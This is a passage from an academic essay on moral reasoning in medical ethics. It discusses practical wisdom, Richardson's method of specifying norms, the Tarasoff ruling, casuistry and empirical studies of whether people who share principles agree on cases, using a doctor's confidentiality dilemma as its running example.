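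*Second Nature, Phronesis, and Ethical Outlooks* reads Aristotle as holding that *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, unites all the ethical virtues, so that there is only one way to shape the practical intellect well. If so, people with a radically different outlook lack practical wisdom. But each side in a deep moral disagreement can say this about the other.

### Conflict between virtues

Honesty, kindness, loyalty and justice seem to conflict as often as principles do, and critics conclude that replacing principles with virtues leaves the same problem. Aristotle answers that the virtues are inseparable. A person can be brave and unfair by nature, but nobody has any virtue in the full sense without practical wisdom, and anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues.

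McDowell supports this with an argument about kindness. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but someone else has a right to it. If kindness were only a tendency to spare people's feelings, it would lead to wrong acts in such cases. If a real virtue never leads to wrong acts, a kind person must also be able to tell when one person's right matters more than another's feelings. Kindness therefore includes the sensitivity that makes people fair, and the same reasoning applies to every other virtue.

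On this account, loyalty to the patient never required the doctor to help the patient endanger his partner, so loyalty does not conflict with concern for the partner. But the doctor then has to know what wisdom recommends before he can tell what loyalty requires, which moves the conflict from between the virtues to inside each of them. The argument also assumes that a real virtue never leads anyone to act wrongly, yet many people would call a woman kind even if she is sometimes kind when she should be firm.

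Aristotle does not suggest that wisdom makes hard choices easy. He imagines a tyrant who holds a man's parents and children and orders him to do something shameful. He remarks that it is sometimes difficult to determine what to choose and what to give up for it, and he offers no formula for deciding.

### Measuring phronesis

If practical wisdom is a real ability, psychologists should be able to study who has it. Researchers at the University of Birmingham's Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues have tried to measure it. Vogler sets out the model that Kristján Kristjánsson and his colleagues had developed by 2020, which gives *phronesis* four functions, each with a corresponding component for measurement: noticing what is ethically important in a situation (moral perception), reconciling considerations that seem to conflict (moral adjudication), connecting the decision with one's overall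 idea of a good life (moral identity), and bringing one's emotions into line with one's judgment (moral emotion).

In response to criticism of the evidence for this model, Shane McLoughlin, Stephen Thoma and Kristjánsson published a revised one in 2025 with ten components instead of four. They used network analysis to map how closely the components are connected and found that they were interconnected. Moral deliberation and what they call aspired moral identity, the kind of person someone hopes to be, were among the most central.

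This fits Aristotle's view that wisdom combines good reasoning with good desires, but it does not show that wisdom is a single capacity. Fitness also has connected components, such as strength, stamina and balance, and a person can train one while neglecting another. The American philosopher Christian Miller raised this kind of doubt in "Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom" (2021), which compares several accounts of how practical wisdom relates to the moral virtues, finds problems with each, and takes seriously the possibility that no such trait exists. Vogler finds it hard to see how any of the four functions could operate without the others, which is a reason to expect them to work together, but separate abilities can do that too.

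Another team, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, emphasises the ability to step back from a problem, balance several points of view and recognise the limits of one's own understanding. These habits are useful for the doctor, but a skilled manipulator could also have them, so a test of them might measure cleverness rather than wisdom.

Tests of practical wisdom are also hard to score. If Hursthouse is right that two wise people can choose differently, one of them will lose marks when the answer key allows only one correct choice. Researchers could score the reasoning instead, but someone who reasons well on paper may still lose his nerve in front of the patient. Vogler also objects to the isolated scenarios on which much research on moral judgment depends. Good character shows over time, and partly in what never occurs to a person to do. The best man's answer about the ticket, for example,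 reveals little about whether he usually plans ahead.

### Practical wisdom and the four questions

Practical wisdom leads to a decision more often than deduction does, because a wise doctor looks for new options as well as judging the existing ones. The doctor may still be left with two acceptable choices if the patient refuses everything. Someone who admires practical wisdom but lacks it gets even less guidance, because "do what a wise doctor would do" rules out very little until one knows what a wise doctor would do.

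The reasons for the verdict are the facts that the wise person treats as salient, such as that the partner does not know about the danger. The fact that a wise person would do something is not a further reason to do it, just as a good doctor's prescription is not what makes a medicine work.

Judgment that adapts to the case, like Aristotle's flexible ruler, can either help or hinder treating like cases alike. A doctor who bends the rule for Mr K is responding to a much lower risk, but a doctor who bends it for a golf partner can also claim to be sensitive to particulars. Requiring a doctor's decisions to be consistent over a whole career gives some protection against such favouritism, as long as the doctor or someone else keeps track of them.

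The greatest weakness of practical wisdom is that its judgments are hard to check. A colleague can verify the facts, ask whether the doctor considered other options and look for signs of fear or favouritism. But if the two still disagree about which facts are salient, each may suspect the other of lacking wisdom, and neither has a test that the other is bound to accept.

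## Refining norms to fit the case

Someone who cannot fulfil two duties as stated may be able to restate one more precisely. Henry Richardson developed this idea, which he called specification, in "Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems" (1990), as an alternative to both deducing verdicts from fixed norms and weighing norms by intuition. Specifying a norm means replacing it with a narrower one that states where, when, how or to whom it applies. According to Furlan, David DeGrazia adapted the method for medical ethics, and Beauchamp and Childress took it up in later editions of their book.

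### Richardson's definition

Richardson treats most norms as holding generally, not always. To compare two norms, he takes the "absolute counterpart" of each, which is the same norm read as if it had no exceptions. As Furlan sets out the definition, a norm p specifies a norm q if it meets three conditions:

1. Whatever satisfies the absolute counterpart of p also satisfies the absolute counterpart of q.
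2. p adds substantive clauses to q, such as who should act, when, where, why, how, by what means or to whom. Rearranging q's logical form or creating an exception is not enough.
3. The added clauses are relevant to q.

The first condition, which Richardson calls extensional narrowing, is stricter than it looks. Beauchamp and Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy, but Richardson doubted that it was one. An advance directive is a document in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. In *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, Joseph DeMarco and Paul Ford illustrate the problem with the case of a patient who changes their mind but never alters the document. A doctor who follows the directive once the patient is unconscious satisfies the narrower norm without respecting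 the patient's autonomy.

Rewording the norm as "respect patients' autonomy by following their advance directives" would meet the condition. But the doctor would then have to judge each time whether following the directive respects the patient's autonomy.

The second condition rules out changing "keep all confidences" to "keep some confidences", because that doesn't specify which ones to keep. The third rules out "keep confidences while wearing a clean white coat", because the coat has nothing to do with confidentiality.

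### Testing an "unless" clause

The obvious way to refine the doctor's duty is "keep confidences unless a third party is in serious danger". Whether this meets the first condition depends on what it means to satisfy a norm.

It might mean only that an act does not violate the norm. Let K be the set of acts that keep a confidence, and D the set of acts that disclose one when a third party is in serious danger. "Keep confidences", read as absolute, permits only the acts in K. The version with "unless" permits K ∪ D. The first condition then requires

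K ∪ D ⊆ K

which is false if D has any members. A doctor who warns the partner complies with the new norm and violates the old one. The clause has loosened the duty, and no norm that permits a warning could count as a specification of "keep confidences".

Alternatively, an act might satisfy a norm only by doing what the norm requires in a situation where it applies. On this reading, a doctor who warns the partner neither satisfies nor violates the version with "unless", because that norm does not apply in his situation. The first condition holds because every act that satisfies this version is an act of keeping a confidence when nobody else is in serious danger, and so is an act of keeping a confidence.

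Richardson needs this second meaning, or his own best-known example would fail. He imagined parents who ask doctors to withhold food and water from a severely malformed newborn, a request that conflicts with the norm against deliberate killing. His narrower norm generally forbids directly killing innocent human beings who have attained self-consciousness, or who have the potential for it and would not be better off dead. Killing a newborn with no such potential does not violate this norm, but it does violate an absolute norm against killing innocent human beings.

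The "unless" clause must also meet the second condition, which rules out merely adding an exception. Beauchamp proposed a similar clause for Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, saying that doctors should respect the refusal unless it amounts to abuse or neglect or violates a right of the child. DeMarco and Ford observe that this seems to break Richardson's ban on adding exceptions, yet also seems to qualify the parents' authority in a substantive way. The ban is hard to apply because we can usually rewrite an exception as a "when" clause. For example, "Keep confidences when they put nobody else in serious danger" permits the same acts as the version with "unless".

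A more useful test is whether the norm still guides the doctor once the danger appears. The version with "unless" merely adds an exception in this sense, because it no longer applies at that point and so would allow him to tell the local newspaper as well as the partner.

A fuller version would state when, how and to whom the doctor may disclose: "If only a warning can protect someone from serious danger, tell the patient first, warn only the person at risk, and reveal no more than that person needs to know." But the doctor would still be disclosing something the patient told him in confidence, so this cannot be a specification of "never disclose what a patient confides". It might be a specification of "respect the trust that patients place in you", if a doctor can disclose this much and still respect a patient's trust, which the patient will probably deny.

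### Choosing between two specifications

Suppose again that the patient will never agree to tell his partner. The doctor could refine both duties together in either of two ways:

| | Duty of confidence | Duty to prevent harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pair | Keep a diagnosis from everyone outside the team treating the patient, including partners. | Protect others from a patient's infection by any means that does not disclose the diagnosis. | Do not warn |
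| Qualified pair | Keep a diagnosis from everyone outside that team when secrecy puts no unsuspecting person in serious danger. | If persuasion fails, warn anyone whom a patient's infection puts in serious danger, revealing no more than necessary. | Warn |

Neither pair contains a conflict, and both meet Richardson's conditions if "satisfy" has its second meaning. Yet the two pairs lead to opposite decisions. Refining the norms is easy, but it is hard to choose which refinement to adopt.

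Richardson uses coherence to choose among specifications. In the version Beauchamp adopts, a specified principle is acceptable if it increases the mutual support among the norms that remain after the kind of adjustment Rawls described, in which norms are revised in light of one another. One norm supports another when the reasons for accepting the first are also reasons for accepting the second.

Beauchamp illustrates the method with doctors who also do research. They must act in the best interests of their present patients, but also produce knowledge that will help future ones. One specification forbids doctors to use their own patients as research subjects. But in some circumstances it may be best for everyone if the same doctors treat and study the same patients. Another specification therefore allows this if the doctors fully disclose the dual role and any conflicts of interest to the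 patients. This specification adds a new duty of disclosure, which is why Beauchamp describes ethics as partly a matter of invention.

The coherence test produces arguments in the doctor's case. Most doctors accept that they may report a patient who is unfit to drive, so a defender of the strict pair has to explain why strangers on the road deserve a protection that the partner does not. The defender could answer that other road users can do nothing about an unfit driver, while people who have sex can take precautions or ask about infections. The doctor could reply that someone in a long and apparently faithful relationship has no reason to ask. This exchange is more informative than a dispute over which duty feels heavier, because each side has to offer a norm or a fact that the other may already accept.

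### The Tarasoff ruling

Courts sometimes have to refine the duty of confidentiality in actual cases. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the therapist's request, the campus police briefly detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff. About two months later Poddar killed her, and her parents sued.

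In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if a patient presents a serious danger of violence. This duty arises when the therapist recognises the danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of the profession. It may require warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The court added that therapists should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and should protect the patient's privacy as far as possible.

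The ruling supplies most of the clauses on Richardson's list. It states who has the duty (therapists), when (on recognising a serious danger of violence), towards whom (the intended victim) and how (with reasonable care and discretion). It meets the first condition as a refinement of "take care to protect others from harm", since a therapist who takes reasonable care to protect an intended victim also follows that broader norm, but as a refinement of "keep confidences" it has the same problem as the "unless" clause.

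Even a good specification like this one can leave much open. Therapists still have to judge what counts as a serious danger and which precautions are reasonable. The duty covers violence, so it does not directly apply to the doctor, whose patient threatens nobody. However, the court relied on earlier decisions that held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

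The majority defended its ruling much as Richardson recommends, by showing that it fitted other duties the law already recognised. Justice William Clark, who dissented, also appealed to the purpose of an accepted norm. He argued that the new duty would increase violence because potentially violent people would avoid treatment or tell their therapists less. He could therefore favour stricter confidentiality without caring any less about victims.

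### Whether specification hides a ranking

Confidentiality takes priority over preventing harm in the strict pair, and the qualified pair reverses that order. Critics suspect that anyone who chooses between such pairs has already ranked the duties. Robert Veatch, whom Furlan quotes, complained that specification seems to imply that "within limited domains, principles can be lexically ranked". If the ranking rests on intuition, specification still depends on intuition, only at an earlier stage. DeMarco and Ford find evidence of this in Richardson's own example of someone deciding whether to use disposable nappies despite their effect on the environment. The reasoning that leads to the refined norm includes balancing.

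The bioethicist Carson Strong tested the method on a more detailed version of the newborn case. A baby girl has trisomy 18, a severe genetic disorder, with serious heart defects and an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach. She has a 10% chance of surviving her first year, and if she does she will have severe mental disabilities. Her parents want the doctors to stop feeding her and not to operate. One of Richardson's specifications requires doctors to respect parents' reasonable choices as long as those choices respect the child's rights. Strong objected that this does not settle the case until we know whether the girl has a right to the operation. DeMarco and Ford add that the norm lets any right of the child override the parents' choice, which gives one side overwhelming weight before anyone has looked at the case.

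Richardson can reply that preferring one specification is different from justifying it. Even a doctor who began by favouring secrecy might change his mind after comparing the partner with the strangers on the road. Ranking danger above confidentiality for one kind of case is also much less objectionable than doing so throughout medicine, because the norm can be sensitive to how much is at stake. These replies work when coherence favours one specification. If it doesn't, the doctor will probably choose the one that protects whatever he thinks matters more.

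Other critics think specification needs an underlying theory. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that specifying and balancing both rely on claims about what is good and bad for people, and so require a theory of the good, which the four principles lack. An account of how bad it is to lose one's privacy compared with one's health would help the doctor, but people who disagree about confidentiality may disagree about that too. *Common morality versus specified principlism* (2000), a reply to Richardson that defends Gert's system, objects that specified principles lack a unifying theory just as the original four do. But Gert's own system also leaves some conflicts unsettled.

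### Specifications that cohere equally well

Like Rawls's method, Richardson's test may leave more than one coherent set of norms. For example, a doctor who adopts the strict pair might decide that reporting unfit drivers is acceptable because drivers hold a state licence and sexual partners do not. Furlan points out that people can specify any principle in many ways, and says defenders of the method have not yet fully explained how to compare the results. *Brevi riflessioni sullo specificazionismo morale, e i suoi limiti* (2025), an Italian article on Richardson's model, finds it useful for clarifying apparent tensions between norms but less effective in hard cases.

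Richardson thought that settling such questions in bioethics would take many practitioners and theorists, building on one another's work over time. Collaboration helps because a specification that suits one doctor's opinions may clash with what nurses, patients and public health officials have learned. The more norms a specification has to fit, the fewer versions will be acceptable. But more than one may still fit, and the doctor cannot wait to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* observes that somebody at the bedside has to make a decision, whereas a university seminar can end in perplexity.

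### Keeping and changing a norm

Furlan argues that Richardson makes two incompatible claims. One is that the first condition keeps a specification faithful to the original norm, since whatever satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one. The other is that specification resolves conflicts by changing the set of norms and modifying their content. Furlan does not think anyone could successfully defend Richardson by distinguishing a norm's essential content, which stays the same, from its inessential content, which can change.

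The contradiction is less clear than Furlan suggests. Suppose a couple resolve to spend less on food, and later decide to do it by eating in restaurants only once a month. If they keep the second resolution and their other spending on food stays the same, they also keep the first. They have adopted a more definite norm without abandoning the old one.

A better version of the objection concerns what happens to the original norm. According to DeMarco and Ford, Richardson allows a specification either to be added to the original or to replace it. If "keep confidences" remains alongside the qualified pair, it still counts against warning the partner, and the doctor still has a conflict. If the qualified pair replaces it, the conflict disappears, but so does the doctor's reason to apologise to the patient after the warning, because the new norm about confidence does not apply to this patient and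 so has not been broken.

DeMarco and Ford distinguish between resolving a conflict, by deciding that one norm takes priority in the case, and dissolving it, by concluding that the norms do not conflict. Specifications tend to dissolve conflicts. Dissolving the conflict is right for a borderline question such as whether doctors may share a diagnosis with the nurse on duty, since nobody owes the patient an apology for that. It is much less plausible when a doctor reveals a secret against a frightened man's wishes. Richardson could keep the older norm as a pro tanto duty that the specification overrides, but he would then be describing a kind of balancing with the result written down.

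### The case for balancing

DeMarco and Ford think doctors should balance conflicting norms openly. They argue that successful specification would produce a rulebook in which doctors look up the right rule for each case. The book would need so many rules that it would be hard to use, and it would contain the conclusions of arguments without the arguments. A doctor who reads "warn if the danger is serious" cannot tell from the rule how its writers weighed the patient's fear or the effect on other patients, and so may not recognise a case in which they would have decided differently.

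They also point out that the facts vary by degree. A risk can range from negligible to certain, and the harm from trivial to fatal. A norm with a threshold treats two patients differently if their risks fall just above and just below it. Balancing can take account of the difference between a 5% risk and a 50% risk without a separate clause for each.

DeMarco and Ford recommend teaching this skill with cases whose facts change. In one seminar they describe, doctors training in high-risk obstetrics discuss whether to resuscitate a baby with trisomy 18 at birth. The teacher might add that the parents have read online about children with the disorder who reached their teens, or that a scan shows none of the usual heart defects. The trainees practise identifying what each new fact changes, and learn to acknowledge what they are giving up even when their decision is right.

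This is good advice for teaching, but it doesn't show that written norms are a mistake. The judges in *Tarasoff* published their reasons along with their rule, and doctors can do the same. Even DeMarco and Ford accept rules of thumb, if they make clear which values someone has balanced. Written norms also let patients know in advance what to expect. A patient deciding whether to be tested would learn more from the qualified pair than from a promise that his doctor will weigh everything carefully.

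### Applying norms and developing them

The philosopher Norbert Paulo drew on legal theory to criticise Richardson. According to Hessler's review of Paulo's book *The Confluence of Philosophy and Law in Applied Ethics*, Paulo distinguishes applying norms, which decides a case without changing them, from developing norms, which revises a norm or adds a new one. Paulo thinks people should work out everything that follows from their existing norms before they change any of them, because otherwise they will invent a rule whenever a case looks awkward.

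He complains that Richardson's method cannot decide a case without altering the norms, so it will lead to excessive regulation. He also objects to Richardson's suggestion that, once norms are specific enough, simply inspecting them will often show what to do. In Paulo's view, this hides the step of interpretation. He prefers deduction from three premises: a universal norm in "if … then" form, a description of the case, and an interpretation that connects the two. For the doctor, they might be:

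1. If a patient's infection puts an unsuspecting person in serious danger and persuasion has failed, the doctor must have that person warned.
2. Persuasion has failed, and the partner, who suspects nothing, has a one-in-five chance of catching a grave disease.
3. A one-in-five chance of catching a grave disease is a serious danger.
4. So the doctor must have the partner warned.

A colleague who thinks the danger is not serious enough can dispute the third premise. Under Richardson's method, the doctor might turn that premise into another norm, although he has only interpreted a word.

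Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, argues that Richardson's method, when stated precisely enough, is strikingly similar to deduction in legal theory. He therefore recommends that principlists, the followers of Beauchamp and Childress, drop specification and rely mainly on deduction, supplemented by a more carefully defined form of balancing. This separates the roles of the two methods more clearly and makes disagreements easier to locate. But the doctor's main problem is justifying the first premise. He has to develop his norms before he can apply them, and Paulo leaves him only balancing for that task.

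### Casuistry

Casuists approach a new case by comparing it with cases that people consider settled. Casuistry has had a bad name since the French philosopher Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits' use of it in the seventeenth century. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended the method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), after working with the National Commission, a US body on research ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medieval casuists described an act by asking who would do it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. Richardson's clauses answer almost the same questions.

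A casuist begins with paradigm cases, whose verdicts are not in dispute, and asks which of them the new case resembles most. Strong compared the baby with trisomy 18 to two other babies with the same defect of the oesophagus. The first also had Klinefelter's syndrome, which would probably cause only mild physical abnormalities and a slightly lower IQ. Doctors should operate on that baby even if the parents refuse. The second also had anencephaly, in which most of the brain is missing, and doctors may follow the parents' wish to stop treatment. Strong concluded that the baby with trisomy 18 was closer to the second, because she was unlikely to live long and would have severe mental disabilities.

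DeMarco and Ford reply that these facts alone justify the verdict. The baby's poor prospects are a reason to respect her parents' decision whether or not anyone mentions anencephaly. They add that a third case might be closer to hers than either of Strong's and have a different verdict. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* defends Richardson by arguing that Strong's casuistry is very similar to specification in structure and function. That seems right, since both methods must identify which facts of a case matter.

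The doctor could compare his patient with Poddar. In both cases, a particular person is in grave danger, does not know it and could act on a warning. But Poddar wanted to kill someone, while the patient wants only to keep a secret. The doctor could also compare his patient with a clerk whose employer asks about the clerk's infection, a case where everyone agrees that a doctor should say nothing. Like the clerk, the patient wants privacy and means no harm. Someone still has to decide whether the similarity in danger or the similarity in intention matters more.

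The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example of this difficulty. A contract with a surrogate mother resembles an agreement with a babysitter because it provides for the care of a child, but it also resembles one with a prostitute because it involves payment for the intimate use of someone's body. The encyclopedia says there is little useful advice about how to choose between such analogies. A difference that matters in one pair of cases may matter less, or not at all, in another. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called the contrary assumption the "additive fallacy". So even if intention makes Poddar much more blameworthy than the doctor's patient, it may have no bearing on whether to warn the person in danger.

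Judges use precedents successfully because they have support that ethics lacks. DeMarco and Ford point out that courts have trained lawyers arguing each side, appeals, and an agreement that even a five-to-four decision binds later courts. In ethics, a verdict that nearly half of thoughtful people reject is a poor starting point. Their example is *Tarasoff*, which has the force of law although bioethicists still disagree about it.

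Paulo suggests that a precedent applies to later cases through the rule behind it. On this view, as Hessler reports, a paradigm case can guide a later one if the two are similar in the respects the rule treats as relevant. This explains how a comparison can justify a verdict, but casuists must again find a way to state the rule exactly. Casuistry is still useful when people agree about cases more readily than about theories. The doctor and a colleague might agree at once about the clerk and the unfit driver, and could then look for a norm that accounts for both cases.

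### Günther and Habermas on application

In *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988), the German legal theorist Klaus Günther proposed a different way to avoid weighing norms, which Habermas adopted in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). They distinguish justifying a norm from applying it. A norm is justified if everyone affected could accept the consequences of people generally following it in typical circumstances. Nobody can foresee every situation, so a justified norm is only a candidate for use in any particular case. To apply norms, people must describe the situation as completely as they can and find the norm appropriate to all its relevant features.

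On this account, "keep confidences" and "prevent harm" are both valid, and the doctor's case does not show that either is mistaken. If warning the partner is appropriate, confidentiality gives way here but remains valid, so the doctor need not write an exception into it each time it gives way. Günther and Habermas's approach also helps prevent hasty decisions, because a doctor who has to describe the whole situation will consider the patient's fear as well as the partner's danger.

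Alexy objected that this reintroduces balancing. A complete description of the doctor's case includes both the danger and the breach of trust, but it does not determine which norm is appropriate. To decide, the doctor has to judge how much each feature matters. The doctor also arrives at a more specific norm, such as "warn a partner in serious danger when persuasion has failed". That norm needs its own justification, so applying norms cannot be wholly separate from justifying them.

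Habermas resisted describing norms as having weight, because he thought this treats duties like goods that people can trade for one another. For him, the appropriate norm is the one that fits the best coherent interpretation of all the valid norms. But the strict and qualified pairs might each belong to a coherent interpretation. If they do, the doctor has no reason to prefer one pair unless he compares the importance of what each protects, as Alexy expects.

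### Putting the four questions to specification

Once the doctor has adopted one of the pairs, specification leads to one verdict in a case where his original duties led to two. It may not determine which pair he should adopt. Even the qualified pair leaves open whether he should warn the partner himself or through an agency, although its last clause supports whichever option reveals less.

The norm's clauses contain the reason for the verdict. If a colleague asks why he warned this partner, the doctor can answer that the partner suspected nothing, was in serious danger and could not have learned of it otherwise. But the norm does not explain why those facts should limit confidentiality, so to justify that, the doctor has to reconstruct the argument that led him to the norm.

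Specification works best when extending a verdict to similar cases. The qualified pair of norms requires a warning for a friend's partner who is in equal danger, but not for Mr K's wife, whose risk is much lower. A doctor could still add a clause to suit a patient he likes. The requirement of relevance excludes the crudest clauses, such as an exemption for members of his golf club, but one for "patients of long standing" might get through because it seems related to trust.

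Someone who disagrees can check the wording against Richardson's three conditions and look for other norms the doctor accepts that do not fit it. A doctor who does not warn patients' partners but reports unfit drivers has to explain why he treats the two cases differently. If he explains it well, a colleague who prefers the qualified pair will have found no inconsistency, and they will have to argue about how much the danger to the partner matters.

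## Whether people who share principles agree on cases

If principles leave some choices open, we should expect people who accept the same principles and know the same facts to decide differently sometimes. Finding people who disagree about cases is much easier than finding out why they disagree.

### What underdetermination predicts

Suppose the doctor's two duties leave open whether to warn the partner. Something else then has to settle the choice, such as a judgment about which duty matters more, a habit or a senior colleague's advice. Underdetermination predicts disagreement only if this other factor varies among doctors. If they all trained at one hospital and picked up the same habits, they might all warn the partner even though their principles did not require it, so agreement does not refute underdetermination.

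Disagreement between doctors who share principles does not prove that the principles leave the case undecided, because the doctors may not have applied them properly. One may have misread a test result or may dislike the patient. Another may have reasoned carelessly or been influenced by a case they had just considered, since the order in which people consider cases affects their verdicts.

A good test would remove these other causes of disagreement. Researchers could give a hundred doctors the same case files, check that they accept the same norms, correct any factual mistakes and let them reconsider. If doctors with very different training then agreed about every case, underdetermination would look doubtful, while lasting disagreement among careful doctors would support it.

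Research ethics committees offer part of this design. When one study runs at several hospitals, a committee at each may review the same protocol under the same national regulations. If one approves it and another rejects it, the difference could still come from a mistake or a difference in information. One committee may have missed a risk that the other noticed, or may know something about its local patients.

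### The National Commission

The best-known evidence about agreement comes from a group whose members did not seem to share principles. In the 1970s the National Commission, created by Congress, advised the US government on research on human subjects. Five of its eleven commissioners were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians. Toulmin (1982), who had worked on its staff, recalled in *Equity and Principles* that many onlookers had expected the commissioners to hold conflicting opinions.

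As long as the commissioners worked like casuists, taking one difficult class of cases at a time, they came close to agreement on almost everything, including details such as how to obtain consent for research on five-year-olds. They diverged when they asked which principles justified their conclusions, with the Catholics giving Catholic principles and the humanists giving humanist ones. In a 2004 interview with HHS, the US health department, Toulmin estimated that perhaps two of the eleven disagreed with the rest on each topic.

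The commissioners held different principles but reached the same verdicts, which is the reverse of what underdetermination predicts. Their agreement is still compatible with underdetermination, because different premises can validly lead to the same conclusion. But Toulmin noticed that the commissioners were surer of their recommendations than of the principles that supposedly supported them. He suspected that they cited principles mainly to reconcile the group's conclusions with their own wider commitments. If he was right, something other than those principles produced the agreement.

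The commissioners did share some principles, however. The Commission's *Belmont Report*, which Tom Beauchamp drafted, sets out three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, another interview from 2004, he recalls that the commissioners agreed completely on these as "three words". When he asked the staff director what the words meant, the director was not sure and doubted that the commissioners were either, so finding out was to be Beauchamp's job.

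The two accounts are compatible if Toulmin was referring to the deeper principles that each commissioner used to justify the shared ones. A Catholic and a humanist can accept respect for persons for different reasons, much as Beauchamp and Childress did with their four principles. But three words of uncertain meaning could not have determined detailed rules about consent. Toulmin told HHS that the commissioners had not thought enough about how to balance the principles in particular situations.

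Beauchamp noticed an unofficial order among the three principles of the *Belmont Report*. The report gives none of them priority, but in practice respect for persons worked as a threshold, because research could not go ahead without adequate consent. Beneficence came next, and justice was a distant third. The commissioners may therefore have agreed partly because they shared an unwritten ranking.

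The recommendations they agreed on were also fairly general. A recommendation about research on young children is itself a norm, and a hospital would still have to apply it when deciding whether to enrol a particular frightened child. Toulmin's story shows that people can agree more readily on narrow norms than on broad ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would agree on individual decisions.

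Toulmin's evidence has other limits. It is his own recollection, as a staff member, of one group, and he used it to argue that rules have only a limited role in ethics. The commissioners also talked to one another for years, so their verdicts were not independent. They may also have agreed because they had a good deal in common, despite their different creeds. Toulmin's own history of Roman law suggests this explanation. The priests who judged disputes in early Rome gave no rules or reasons for their decisions, and he thinks people trusted them because the city was small and its citizens had similar ideas of fairness.

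### Consensus and compromise

Members of a committee can also agree on a recommendation while disagreeing about what is right. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, separates "overlapping consensus", in which people reach the same conclusion from different premises, from compromise, in which they endorse a position that still conflicts with their own views. His example is Britain's Warnock Committee, which had to decide whether to allow research on human embryos. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, and others thought the medical benefits mattered more. The majority recommended allowing research for up to 14 days after fertilisation. A member could support this for the sake of a common policy and still believe all such research was wrong.

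Committees have a practical reason to compromise. Morris Abram, who chaired a later US commission on medical ethics, and the lawyer Susan Wolf argued that a body with no power except persuasion needs to be nearly unanimous to have any effect. Benjamin reports the criticism that this commission replaced a right to health care with a weaker obligation on society to provide access to it, because its members and staff could not agree on the language of rights. Toulmin counted dissenters, which cannot show how many other members had made such concessions.

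Sometimes even compromise fails. One hospital ethics committee tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them. The members could not agree on whether pregnant patients had the same right as other adults to refuse a life-saving transfusion. After two years and many changes of mind, they gave up on guidelines and settled for describing the competing principles, leaving the decision to the patient and the clinician.

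This looks much like the doctor's predicament, since the members could list the principles together but could not choose between them. But part of their dispute was over whether the fetus counted as a second patient, which is a question about whom a principle protects, not only how much weight it should get.

Agreement seems to be more common in consultations about individual patients. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology*, everyone involved agreed on a recommendation in 21 of 27 consultations. Thirteen of these recommendations were to start or continue treatment, seven were to limit it, and one set out what to do under different prognoses. The participants could correct one another's mistakes and look for options that everyone could accept, which is what O'Neill recommends. But no second group considered the same patients independently, and another group might have agreed just as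 unanimously on a different recommendation.

### Ethics consultants and the vegetative state

Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking avoided this problem in a survey published in 1993 by asking people to respond separately to identical cases. They surveyed people attending the annual meeting of the Society for Bioethics Consultation, with a sample of 154 and a response rate of 77%. Most respondents sat on ethics committees, and 62% worked as ethics consultants, who advise hospitals on difficult decisions.

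Each of the seven cases involved a patient in a persistent vegetative state, in which a person is awake at times but shows no sign of awareness. Fox and Stocking varied what the patient's advance directive said and what the family wanted, and asked respondents what they would recommend about life-prolonging treatment.

The respondents broadly agreed about only one of the seven cases. In that case, both the directive and the family favoured stopping treatment, and 93% of respondents recommended stopping all of it. Recommendations in the other six cases varied considerably. The patient's wishes mattered to the respondents, but none of them followed the directive every time. Their answers also depended on the family's wishes, the law, the use of scarce resources, and whether they would want such treatment themselves.

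This pattern is much closer to what underdetermination predicts. The respondents read the same descriptions and agreed when the main considerations favored the same answer. Carelessness would not explain this well, since a careless reader can misread an easy case too. But people may make more mistakes on difficult cases, so error could account for some of the variation.

The influence of personal preference can be interpreted in two ways. A consultant who would want treatment for herself may be biased and ignore a directive that should have settled the matter. Or the principles may leave the choice open, and she may decide by her own preference. To tell these apart, one would need to know what the principles required in each case, which is the question in dispute.

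Fox and Stocking did not establish that the respondents accepted the same principles. One respondent may consider a directive binding while another treats it as evidence of what the patient wanted, even though people who attend the same professional meeting have probably read many of the same books. The respondents also gave recommendations, which can differ from moral judgments. A consultant might think it right to stop treatment but advise against stopping for fear of a lawsuit.

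Fox and Stocking's most direct evidence comes from their attempt to compare the recommendations with established guidelines, most of which they found too equivocal for the purpose. A consultant who accepted such a guideline and made no mistakes could still be unsure which recommendation followed from it. The consultants' errors or biases could explain the variation in their answers, but not the ambiguity of the guidelines. However, that ambiguity is a fault in those particular guidelines, and someone might have written better ones.

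### Whether the weight of a principle predicts a verdict

People who accept the same principles may disagree because they rank them differently. If so, knowing how much weight each person gives to each principle should help predict their verdicts. In *The four principles*, Page (2012) tested this prediction with 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland.

She used the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress and added confidentiality and truth-telling, which makes six principles and 15 possible pairs. For each pair, the students chose the more important principle and rated the strength of their preference on a scale from 1 to 9. A standard method then turned each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1. If the answers are perfectly consistent, the rating of principle i over principle j equals the ratio of their weights:

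rᵢⱼ = wᵢ / wⱼ

For example, someone who rates non-maleficence at 2 over autonomy, and autonomy at 2 over truth-telling, should rate non-maleficence at 4 over truth-telling.

The students also read four medical scenarios and rated, on seven-point scales, how ethical an action was and whether they would do the same. In one scenario, as in the doctor's case, a right to confidentiality conflicts with possible harm to other people. The person with the secret is himself a doctor, Dr Heron, and the people at risk are his future patients.

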